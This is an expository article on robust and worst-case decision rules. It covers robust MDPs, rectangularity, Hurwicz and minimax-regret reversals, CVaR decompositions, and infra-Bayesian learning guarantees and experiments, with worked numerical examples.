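Engineers who plan over many steps face the same choice between consistency and accuracy. They often model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each move yields a reward and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and move. A discount factor γ, below 1, gives later rewards less weight. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner doesn't know the transition probabilities and wants the policy with the best worst case over a set of them. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent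 El Ghaoui, published the standard methods in 2005.

These methods assume that the set is rectangular, which here means that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and move independently of the others. The value of a state s then satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives as

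V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in Θ(s, a) of E_p[V(next state)] }.

The planner starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this works. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which it chooses transition probabilities. Ordinary processes are easy to solve because the decision-maker can choose separately in each state, and rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom. A weaker version also has a Bellman equation. In that version, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the agent's different actions in that state may be linked, and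 the agent's best policy may have to pick actions at random.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors in which a traveller moves among n towns and earns 1 on each visit to their home town. An adversary sets the odds of taking each road to keep the traveller away from home. The probabilities of arriving in each town from all the others must add up to 1, so the adversary can't set each town's odds independently. The traveller's expected return can't go below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can push it that low exactly when some route visits every town once before returning home. Deciding whether a map has such a route is a famously hard problem, so computing the worst case is at least as hard.

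Rectangularity makes the problem easier to solve by giving the adversary more hypotheses, but it also makes the resulting policies more cautious. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on its first leg with probability p and 10 on its second leg with probability 1 − p, because the same wind helps on one leg and hinders on the other. If p can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected total is 10 for every p. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose p separately for each leg, with 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The worst-case expected total is then only 4, and the planner would turn the trip down for a sure 6.

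Averaging hypotheses step by step can also lower the guarantee. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two moves always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tries a move at random and then sticks with whichever works expects a total of 4.29. If the set also includes every intermediate case, in which the first move works with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the guarantee falls to 2.37, because at p = ½ the moves are equally good and the agent has nothing to learn. This is consistent with the earlier point that making the set convex doesn't lower the guarantee. Averaging the two original hypotheses means tossing one coin to decide which move works from then on, whereas p = ½ means tossing a new coin at every step.

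Infra-Bayesian agents can use hypotheses of this type. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, describes decision processes in which each transition is given by a set of probability distributions. If future rewards are discounted and the process has no final step, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

### The Hurwicz reduction after an observation

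Kosoy's argument still works if the agent chooses once among whole policies, because a policy, like any action, has a utility in each state. The proof constructs a set Θ_t by averaging Θ with μ*, the distribution most favourable to the winning policy. Maximin over Θ_t then picks a Hurwicz-optimal policy. Difficulty arises when the agent receives an observation and recomputes the set.

Suppose there are three states, every distribution is allowed, and t = 0.7. The agent will learn whether state 1 is true. If it is, the agent receives 10. If not, the agent chooses between g, which pays 10 in state 2 and nothing in state 3, and h, which pays 2 in both.

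| | Plan to take g | Plan to take h |
|---|---|---|
| Utility in states 1, 2, 3 | 10, 10, 0 | 10, 2, 2 |
| Hurwicz score at the start | 3 | 4.4 |
| Maximin over Θ_t at the start | 3 | 4.4 |
| Hurwicz score after "not state 1" | 3 | 2 |
| Maximin after updating each distribution in Θ_t | 0 | 2 |
| Maximin after recomputing Θ_t | 3 | 2 |

The Hurwicz agent initially plans to take h. Either plan has a best case of 10 in state 1, so the possibility of getting 10 from g doesn't raise that plan's score. Once the agent learns that state 1 is false, the best case for g becomes state 2, and the agent switches to g. This happens for every t above 0 and below 0.8.

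In Kosoy's construction, μ* makes state 1 certain, so Θ_t requires a probability of at least 0.3 on state 1. The observation rules out state 1, which carried all of the optimism in Θ_t. An agent that updates this set is then completely pessimistic about states 2 and 3 and takes h, as planned. An agent that builds a new set after the observation must put at least 0.3 on state 2, and it takes g. Building a new set therefore matches what the Hurwicz agent would do at each moment, while updating the original one matches the policy that agent chose at the start. With the infra-Bayesian update, the two plans keep their scores of 3 and 4.4, so the agent again follows the original policy.

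The set of all distributions is rectangular for this observation, which prevents a maximin agent from reversing, but the Hurwicz agent still reverses. The reduction can also turn a rectangular set into a non-rectangular one. If μ* made state 2 certain, every distribution in Θ_t would give state 2 a probability of at least 0.3. The minimum probability of state 2 given "not state 1" would then rise as "not state 1" became less likely, so the worst-case Bellman equation would no longer apply to Θ_t directly.

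### Regret and forgone options

Minimax regret can produce a reversal even when the agent learns nothing, because its offsets depend on the menu, which shrinks as the agent acts. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard. The payoffs below fit the conditions of their example.

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day 1 | Day 2, forgone plan left out | Day 2, forgone plan kept |
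|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 9 | 0 | 7 | | |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

On the first day, the student decides to play and then study. By the second day, it is too late to study on both days. If the student drops that plan from the comparison, the best possible result for a hard exam falls from 9 to 4. Playing again then has the smaller regret, so the student procrastinates. If the student still measures regret against the forgone plan, the offsets don't change and the student studies as planned.

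Halpern and Leung prove that keeping forgone plans in the menu always prevents reversals if the agent receives no new information. If it does receive information, it must still keep those plans, and its beliefs must also satisfy a condition similar to rectangularity. As with the infra-Bayesian update, consistency requires the agent to consider results it can no longer obtain.

### Tail risk over many steps

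When an agent knows the odds, the entropic rule gives the same answer whether the agent scores the total reward at once or works backwards from the last step, treating each score as a sure amount in the step before. This works because the exponential of a sum is a product. If later rewards are discounted, θ shrinks by the discount factor at each step.

CVaR, the average over the worst share β of outcomes, can give a different value when applied separately at each step than when applied to the total. Suppose each of two steps independently costs 100 with probability 0.1, and β = 0.1. The total is 200 with probability 0.01 and 100 with probability 0.18, so the average cost in the worst tenth of cases is 110. An agent that applies CVaR separately at each step treats both costs as certain and gets 200.

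Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the CVaR of the total cost is the worst expected cost under bounded errors in the model. An adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at each step, as long as the factors along any history multiply to at most 1/β. This follows from CVaR's density cap, because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In the example, this limit gives the adversary a budget of 10. The adversary can use all of it to make the first failure certain, which leaves the second at its true probability, for an expected cost of 100 + 10 = 110. Applying CVaR at every step gives the adversary a new budget each time. This corresponds to a rectangular set, and Chow and colleagues call it very conservative.

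The shared budget makes CVaR inconsistent over time if the agent keeps using the same β. Suppose that after a first failure the agent can pay 50 to insure against a second. At the start the agent plans not to, because buying the insurance would raise the CVaR of the total cost from 110 to 150. After the failure, the agent recalculates with β = 0.1, values the uninsured risk at 100, and buys the insurance. To keep to the plan, the agent must track how much of the budget the adversary has used. Here the adversary has used all of it, so the agent should compare the price of 50 with the expected cost of 10 and decline the insurance.

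Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea that adds the remaining risk level to the state and solves a Bellman equation. They claimed that it finds the best policy for every β at once. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, disproved the claim with a small example. An agent starts in A or B with equal probability, and β = 0.5. In B it receives 10. In A it chooses between 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. Choosing 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the best possible CVaR is 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

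The algorithm gets the order of moves wrong. It lets the adversary choose the probability of A first and then picks the agent's best response, which is the safe option if that probability is below 0.6 and the gamble if it is above. The adversary does best at 0.6, where both options are worth 4. A real agent has to fix its policy before the adversary chooses. The order didn't matter in earlier sections because the minimax theorem applied, but it doesn't apply here, and randomising between the two options can't raise the agent's CVaR above 0.

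The equivalence between CVaR and bounded model errors still holds after this correction, as does the method of splitting CVaR into steps for a policy fixed in advance. For entropic value at risk, which is maximin over all distributions within a KL limit, Hau and colleagues showed that a published decomposition fails even for a fixed policy, and they supplied a correct one. Value at risk, the incoherent measure, does have a valid decomposition for choosing policies, because its formula contains a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and two maxima can be taken in either order with the same result.

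Godbout and Durand (2025) showed in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that when a policy responds to the running risk level, the Bellman equation can overestimate the policy's true CVaR but never underestimates it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting β, so no repair of the algorithm can make it do everything Chow and colleagues claimed. They advise training a separate policy for each level of risk. Algorithms that track the reward accumulated so far, instead of the running risk level, are unaffected, but they have to handle an extra variable that is continuous and unbounded.

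## Can an agent learn while using a worst-case rule?

An agent can update its beliefs consistently and still never find out how its environment works. Kosoy and Appel use a worst-case rule in infra-Bayesianism because it lets them prove guarantees for agents without an exactly true hypothesis.

### When the truth isn't among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner's problem is realizable if its prior gives the true hypothesis any positive weight. The learner's predictions then approach the true probabilities for the policy it is following, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. If the prior gives the true hypothesis no weight, the problem is non-realizable, and the predictions may never settle.

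Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates this with a forecaster who assumes that coin flips are independent, with the same unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely. After n flips with h heads, the forecast for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast settles near ½, which is a reasonable approximation. But if the runs double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run of bad predictions also lasts twice as long as the one before. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, so the forecast for heads is 22/33, or 2/3, and the next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run the forecast has dropped to about 1/3, just before 64 heads in a row.

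Adding hypotheses doesn't solve the problem in general, because an agent can't exactly model a world that contains both itself and other agents that may be modelling it. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that researchers have done very little work on reinforcement learning in this setting.

A reader of Gelb's article objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule it can't compute. For example, one rule gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, and another gives the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but a learner who can choose the network can tell them apart by asking about one in which all n points are connected to one another. The first rule gives n for that network, and the second gives 1. Kosoy replied that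 such cases are contrived. She thinks it extremely implausible that engineers could specify a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that includes an exact description of the universe.

Non-realizability can also cost an agent money. Another of Gelb's examples has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who can predict both the answers and a bettor's replies, chooses which question to ask. The bettor gains 1.1 for a correct reply, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his reply doesn't affect the answer, values the bet at 0.05 and accepts. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he gets wrong, so on average he gets 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

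Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a probability set that contains every way Omega might choose the question. Any reply loses money in the worst case, so she declines. If Omega were in fact choosing at random, this caution would cost her 0.05 a round. (The example requires Omega to foresee coin tosses too. Otherwise, either bettor could guarantee an average gain of 0.05 by answering at random.)

### A prior over partial descriptions

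Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a probability set that specifies only what the agent can model. Kosoy's example is a hypothesis that limits the probability of having a stroke in the next few seconds. An agent can learn this limit and plan accordingly, even if it has no model of most other events. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't know.

The agent also has a prior, which gives each probability set Θᵢ a weight wᵢ. An action's score is the weighted average of its worst cases over the sets. This is still maximin over a single probability set, which contains every mixture w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … with each μᵢ taken from Θᵢ. The two scores are equal because the adversary can choose a distribution from each Θᵢ independently. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. They contrast it with a Knightian mixture, in which the agent pools the sets without weights and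 takes the worst case over all of them.

A forum reader's example shows why the weights matter. The reader wanted a gambler choosing between slot machines to be able to ignore the possibility that a meteor might crash through the ceiling. Appel replied that the gambler could give 95% of the weight to the ordinary game and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. The numbers below illustrate his answer.

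| Action | Ordinary game | Anything could happen: worst case | Score with weights of 95% and 5% | Score without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play machine A | 6 | 0 | 5.70 | 0 |
| Play machine B | 5 | 0 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Spend the day saying goodbye | 3 | 2 | 2.95 | 2 |
| Phone home, then play A | 5.98 | 1 | 5.73 | 1 |

If the machines are the only options, the meteor hypothesis gives both the same score, so it doesn't affect the choice. A hypothesis that a "meteor of bliss" will make everything wonderful whatever the gambler does wouldn't affect the choice either, because it would add the same amount to every score.

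The reader pointed out that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would still be worth something if a meteor were coming. Without weights, the gambler would spend the whole day on goodbyes, but with weights that is far too much time for a precaution, and only a short phone call is worth making. So infra-Bayesian agents can be as pessimistic as maximin over outcomes or much less so, depending on whether the designer puts a possibility in a weighted hypothesis of its own.

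Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian simplicity prior also makes a more believable assumption about the universe. It needs to assume only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit. People often justify Solomonoff's simplicity prior by saying that the universe is simple, but a simple universe couldn't contain an agent that used this prior, because the prior is uncomputable. A computable version would have to assume that the universe is also easy to compute, which Kosoy considers false.

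### What counts as learning

Suppose an agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ, and we measure utility as the discounted average reward per round. The closer γ is to 1, the less a period of experimentation lowers this average. The agent's regret under a hypothesis is the highest utility any policy can guarantee under that hypothesis, minus the utility the agent's policy guarantees. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a policy for each γ such that the regret under every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

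This benchmark is less demanding than the one in minimax regret, which compares an action with the best choice for someone who knows the true distribution. But the guarantee holds without a complete description of the environment. If the true environment has the property described by one of the hypotheses, in the limit the agent earns at least as much as that property allows it to guarantee. Kosoy gives this as the reason for using the worst case, and says that best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee.

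Some classes of hypotheses aren't learnable under any rule. Suppose one of two buttons leads to heaven forever and the other to hell, and the agent has one hypothesis for each arrangement. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a policy that presses the left button with probability x has a regret of x in one case and 1 − x in the other, so its regret is at least ½ in one of the two cases. Infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve this problem of irreversible mistakes.

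Without such traps, an agent can learn even when an adversary sets the payouts. Suppose slot machine h always pays 2, while f pays anything from 0 to 10, as an adversary decides each round. The agent plays whichever machine has the higher average payout so far and tries the other one less and less often. The adversary can let f pay 10 for a while and then nothing, but the agent switches back to h once f's average drops below 2. Whatever the adversary does, the agent's long-run average is at least about 2, which is the most it could have guaranteed. Kosoy says agents can also learn in environments with finitely many states if they can always get from any state to any other. Weaker conditions, such as being able to return to the start, can also be enough.

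If a class is learnable and the prior gives every hypothesis in it some weight, a policy that maximises the weighted score will learn the class without a special learning procedure. The guarantee is weaker for hypotheses with less weight, because regret under a hypothesis is at most the average regret over the prior divided by that hypothesis's weight. Under a simplicity prior, 20 extra bits of description loosen this bound by a factor of about a million.

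### Which decision rules allow learning?

Kosoy asked whether an agent could still learn if infra-Bayesianism replaced maximin with another rule. In her setup, a hypothesis and a policy together determine a set of probability distributions over what the agent will do and observe in a short stretch of time, starting at a randomly chosen step. A decision rule is any continuous function that scores such a set. She asked which of these functions still allow regret, measured by the function itself, to go to zero. She stated her answers without proofs.

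Maximin passes this test for the environments just described, and so does the Hurwicz rule for every t. The slot machine example suggests why. In a single choice with t = 0.7, the Hurwicz rule scores f at 3 and h at 2, so it gives up h's guaranteed 2 for a chance at f's 10. Over many rounds the agent can have nearly both, because it can try f and go back to h if f does badly. Its worst average is then about 2 and its best is about 10, for a score of about 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. No policy can have a worst case above 2 or a best case above 10, so this one is nearly optimal for every t.

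According to Kosoy, agents also seem able to learn with any rule, such as maximax, whose score never falls when the probability set grows. An agent using such a rule can act as if nature were cooperating with it. Kosoy doesn't find these rules very interesting.

But an agent that adds the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another can't learn in general. For example, suppose a shop cares about money and reputation. Campaign b always earns 0.2 units of each, while campaign a earns 1 unit of just one of them. The shop considers three hypotheses about a.

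| Hypothesis about a | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| It always earns money | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.4 |
| It always earns reputation | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.4 |
| It earns either one, as an adversary decides | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.4 |

To have low regret under the first two hypotheses, the shop must run campaign a almost every time if it keeps earning money or keeps earning reputation. Under the third hypothesis, the adversary can imitate either pattern. The shop could therefore end up with almost no money or almost no reputation, and the rule counts both losses even though they can't happen together. The shop's policy scores close to 0 under this hypothesis, whereas always running b would score 0.4. The shop can't have low regret under all three hypotheses, however much time it has.

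Kosoy posed as an open problem whether any rules are learnable other than the Hurwicz rules and those that assume a cooperative nature. Any such rules would provide new versions of infra-Bayesianism. If there are none, that would be a new argument for maximin, since as far as she knew nobody had used learnability as an axiom of decision theory. The problem still appears to be open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) compares every agent with its maximin value and doesn't consider other rules.

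### How fast can an agent learn?

A learnable class guarantees success only in the limit, so Appel and Kosoy also studied how regret grows over a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round, the agent picks an action, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns each action a closed, convex set of probability distributions over observations. M is true if nature always draws the observation from a distribution in the set for the chosen action. Nature may change distributions from round to round and react to what the agent has done.

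The agent's regret against a true model is T times the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under the model, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment that fits the model. For a class ℋ of models, the main theorem limits this regret for an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions:

regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε(ℋ) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

The algorithm relies on a running estimate of what each action will produce, and most of the quantities in the bound describe how good that estimate is.

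- β limits the total inaccuracy. In each round, the inaccuracy is the squared distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution that the true model allows, averaged over the agent's possible actions. (The distance is the Hellinger distance, whose square is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible observations.)
- α limits the total optimism, which is the amount by which the estimated rewards exceed the true expected rewards.
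- δ is the largest probability with which each of these limits may fail.
- dec_ε(ℋ) is the decision-estimation coefficient, the regret per round that the agent may have to risk because it can't yet tell some models apart.

To calculate the coefficient, suppose the agent has a given estimate and chooses probabilities for its actions. An opponent then puts weights on the models. The weights must add up to at most 1, and the weighted average of the models' squared distances from the estimate must be at most ε². The opponent chooses the weights to maximise the weighted gap between each model's best guaranteed reward and the reward that the estimate predicts for the agent. The agent chooses its probabilities to make this maximum as small as possible. The coefficient is this minimised value for the least favourable estimate.

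An estimate can be accurate but too optimistic. Suppose the true model guarantees only that an action's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is actually 0.8 and the estimate is always 0.9, the estimate is consistent with the model but always too high. An ordinary Bayesian model gives an exact distribution, so an accurate estimate can't be too optimistic in this way.

Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor who, if the model is true, profits whenever the market's forecast is far from what the model allows. A pessimistic bettor profits when the forecast rewards are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts stayed bad, one bettor would eventually own more than their total wealth, which is impossible.

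For a finite class of models, this method gives β = ln(2|ℋ|/δ), where |ℋ| is the number of models, and an α that grows roughly as √T. Suppose there are 1,000 models and the coefficient equals ε, which is a favourable case. With a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the three terms of the bound are about 7,600, 5,400 and 2,000, so the average regret is at most 0.015 per round. With 100 million rounds and δ = 0.0001, the bound on average regret drops to about 0.0016.

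Several models can be true at once. An agent with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. It can therefore take advantage of a favourable environment if one of its models describes what makes that environment favourable.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to robust Markov decision processes with episodes of H steps, S states and A moves. Over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret bound grows as √(H²S³AT), while the best earlier bound grows as H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Part of the gain in H comes from a stricter limit on total rewards. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can also achieve regret proportional to √T. Their lower bounds show that if the coefficient shrinks too slowly as ε falls, no algorithm can keep regret below a constant multiple of T^p for any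 fixed p < 1.

### What the guarantees leave out

David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesian learning during a research scholarship, concluded that its general guarantees are still weak. He worried that a policy could have low regret under every hypothesis and still make an obvious mistake in the real environment.

Suppose an agent loses 3 for each bad observation and another 1 each time it pulls a lever that never helps. Its hypotheses limit the probability of a bad observation in each round. The agent pulls the lever as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate, and never pulls it again once they stop. The alternation soon ends unless a hypothesis gives the adversary complete control. An adversary with complete control can make every observation bad, for a loss of 3 per round. Alternating the observations would cause an average loss of only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per round, so the adversary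 has no reason to do it. The policy therefore has low regret under all these hypotheses, but if the real environment happens to alternate, the agent pulls the useless lever forever.

The agent can avoid this mistake with one more hypothesis, that every second observation is good. Under this hypothesis, the best policy loses 1.5 a round and the lever policy loses 2.5. An advantage over classical learning is that the hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole pattern. For example, suppose the bad observations come in exactly the rounds whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1, about 61% of them. No process with finitely many states produces this sequence. But the agent could have the hypothesis that observations are always good in rounds divisible by 4 or 9, which leaves two thirds of the rounds to the adversary. A sensible policy loses at most 2 a round under this hypothesis.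 If the sequence triggered the lever mistake, the adversary could produce that sequence and make the agent lose 3 × 0.61 + 1, or about 2.8 a round. An agent with low regret under the hypothesis therefore can't make the mistake.

Matolcsi thought that an agent would need many detailed hypotheses of this kind to account for most of the good things that happen to it. He imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things then happen that none of its hypotheses explain, the regret bounds no longer prevent it from touching the stove. Kosoy agreed that the bounds allow this, but replied that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worth trying, and that all learners have to explore. She also looked for a stronger condition to rule out the behaviour, but withdrew her first proposal because there might be no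 single policy that satisfies it for every true hypothesis.

One suggested remedy is a hypothesis that the average loss from events the agent can't model is limited. Matolcsi objected that the average has to cover some period. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of bad luck will eventually violate the limit. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent might have to spend much of it testing the hypothesis.

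Ordinary Bayesian learning also does better than Kosoy and Appel's introductory example for infra-Bayesianism might suggest. In that example, every other bit of a sequence is predictable and the rest can be anything. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of Solomonoff's prior learns to predict the predictable bits, even if the others follow an uncomputable pattern. When he wrote, nobody knew whether this also holds if the predictable bits are only probably 1.

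### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In ordinary slot-machine problems, an agent given a single prior as its only hypothesis behaved exactly like a Bayesian, as the theory predicts.

In their next test, one arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change these probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, because that arm guarantees an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. Its regret can't exceed 0.3 per round, while the regret from always pulling the first arm could reach 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of a single pair of probabilities,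 with both at an end of their ranges. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. They add that the test doesn't show meaningful learning, since the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first kept paying more.

Their agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only the closed box yields 10q on average and taking both yields 1 + 10(1 − q), so the first choice is better when q is above 0.55. The agent correctly switched at that point. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn here either.

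In the trap bandit, the agent did have to learn which of two arms paid better. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, each pull of the better-paying arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but no weights on safe and risky worlds, like the gambler in the last column of the meteor table. The greedy Bayesian agents always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

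| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

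The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. The wrong prior was almost as harmful when the Bayesian used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acting as if it were true. That agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.645. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution greatly increased its regret, because it learned which arm gave a reward more often and then avoided it. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls.

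The difference was large only because the Bayesian's prior was very wrong. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. At that rate, if the world is risky with probability p, the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10p on average and the other arm 0.3. A Bayesian who knows that the trapped arm pays more often should therefore still avoid it whenever p is above 4%. A Bayesian who thought the safe and risky worlds equally likely would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment thus supports using a worst-case rule when a designer might otherwise be confidently wrong about a catastrophic risk, but not when an even prior is available or the risk really is small.

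Aryal and colleagues say that their agent works only with small sets of hypotheses, and that extending it to large sets and continuous states is an open problem. Its regret bounds also grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The bounds for Appel and Kosoy's algorithm grow more slowly, but that algorithm takes too much computation to use on large problems.

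## How should the hypothesis set of a cautious AI agent be chosen?

A maximin agent can behave like anything from an ordinary Bayesian to a complete pessimist, depending on its probability set. So we can predict very little about how an agent will behave just from knowing that it uses a worst-case rule. A badly chosen set can make the agent either useless or reckless.

### When the data stop mattering

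*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a policymaker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo. In the paper's main example, other countries have already tried the policy, and the policymaker has an estimate of its effect in each, with a normally distributed error. The policymaker assumes that the effects in two countries can't differ by more than a fixed multiple of how dissimilar the countries are. Even a perfect estimate from the most similar country would therefore leave a range of possible effects at home.

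A decision rule turns the estimates into the share of the population that gets the policy. Let U be the unknown effect at home, and let the status quo be worth 0. A rule that gives the policy to an expected share s of the population has expected welfare sU. Never adopting the policy guarantees 0. Any rule that sometimes adopts it has negative expected welfare for some negative U, because errors in the estimates could still lead the rule to adopt a harmful policy. Maximin therefore keeps the status quo whatever the data, even if the estimated benefit is enormous in every other country.

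Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for a general class of problems. Their condition is that the status quo's worst possible welfare is just as low among the cases in which the new policy would be no better. This always holds when the welfare of the status quo is known. It fails if, for example, the status quo could end in disaster but only in cases where the new policy would prevent it. If both options could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is usually a maximin choice, which is no more helpful. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace the complaint to Leonard Savage, who raised it in 1951.

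The policymaker in this theorem commits to a rule before seeing the data, and the hypothesis set never shrinks. A policymaker who forms the set after seeing the data can learn from them. In an illustration by Montiel Olea and colleagues, the estimate from the most similar country has a standard error of 3.9, and the effect at home could differ from the effect there by up to 18.75. If the estimate is 30, a 95% confidence interval for the effect in that country runs from about 22.4 to 37.6. Allowing for that difference, the effect at home is at least 3.6, so the policymaker adopts the policy. If the estimate is 10, the effect at home could be as low as −16.4, so the policymaker keeps the status quo.

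Minimax regret also responds to the data, though it doesn't always give a single answer. With the same values, one optimal rule gives the policy to 77% of the population after an estimate of 10 and to everyone after an estimate of 19. Another gives it to 76% and 91% after the same two estimates. Any average of these two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules. Dominance can't narrow the choice either, because Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in such problems any rule that does worse than another in some cases does better than it in others.

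### Adding and removing scenarios

A planner who lists scenarios by hand faces a different difficulty, because a few of the scenarios can determine the answer. As an earlier section explained, Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner sets n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios fix the answer. Suppose a planner chooses one capacity and pays 1 for each unit of difference between capacity and demand, and demand could be 10, 20, 30 or 40. Minimax cost picks 25, halfway between the extremes. Deleting the scenarios with demands of 20 and 30 changes nothing, but adding one with a demand of 60 moves the answer to 35. Minimax regret gives the same answers, since a planner who knew the demand would pay nothing.

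The theorem requires that the planner can choose any compromise between two plans, that the plans costing no more than a given amount in a scenario form a convex set, and that each version of the problem has only one solution. It doesn't cover yes-or-no decisions. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three possible projects in which five scenarios all affect the choice.

They suggest limiting the probabilities of extreme scenarios instead of leaving them out. In the capacity example, experts might agree that a demand of 60 is no more likely than a demand of 40. The worst distribution for a small capacity then gives 40 and 60 equal probability, and the planner builds 30. The extreme scenario moves the answer half as far as it would without the limit. The plan's expected cost is at most 20 if the experts are right, but 30 if demand is certain to be 60.

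### Is pessimism ever justified?

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected to using maximin in ethics. He imagined someone in New York who could take a dull local job or fly to Chicago for a much better one. Since the plane might crash, maximin over outcomes recommends the dull job.

Harsanyi's objection is weaker against maximin over a probability set. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 50 and death −1,000,000. If the traveller is sure that the probability of a crash is at most one in a million, the Chicago job has a worst-case expected value of about 99, and maximin picks it. If the traveller allows a probability of up to one in 10,000, that value drops just below zero and maximin picks New York. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on which probabilities a sensible person should rule out.

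In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) separates two reasons for attending to bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who can't settle on exact probabilities act as if the probabilities are unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, where people give worse outcomes more weight even when they know the probabilities. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both the Precautionary Principle and John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Either reason can also support giving extra weight to the worst case without ignoring everything else.

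An ambiguity-averse agent should become less cautious as evidence narrows its hypothesis set, but a risk-avoiding agent should stay cautious even after it has learned the odds. For example, an agent that uses CVaR averages only the worst outcomes of a known distribution. A designer who wants an agent to keep avoiding risk shouldn't expect that from a hypothesis set that shrinks with data.

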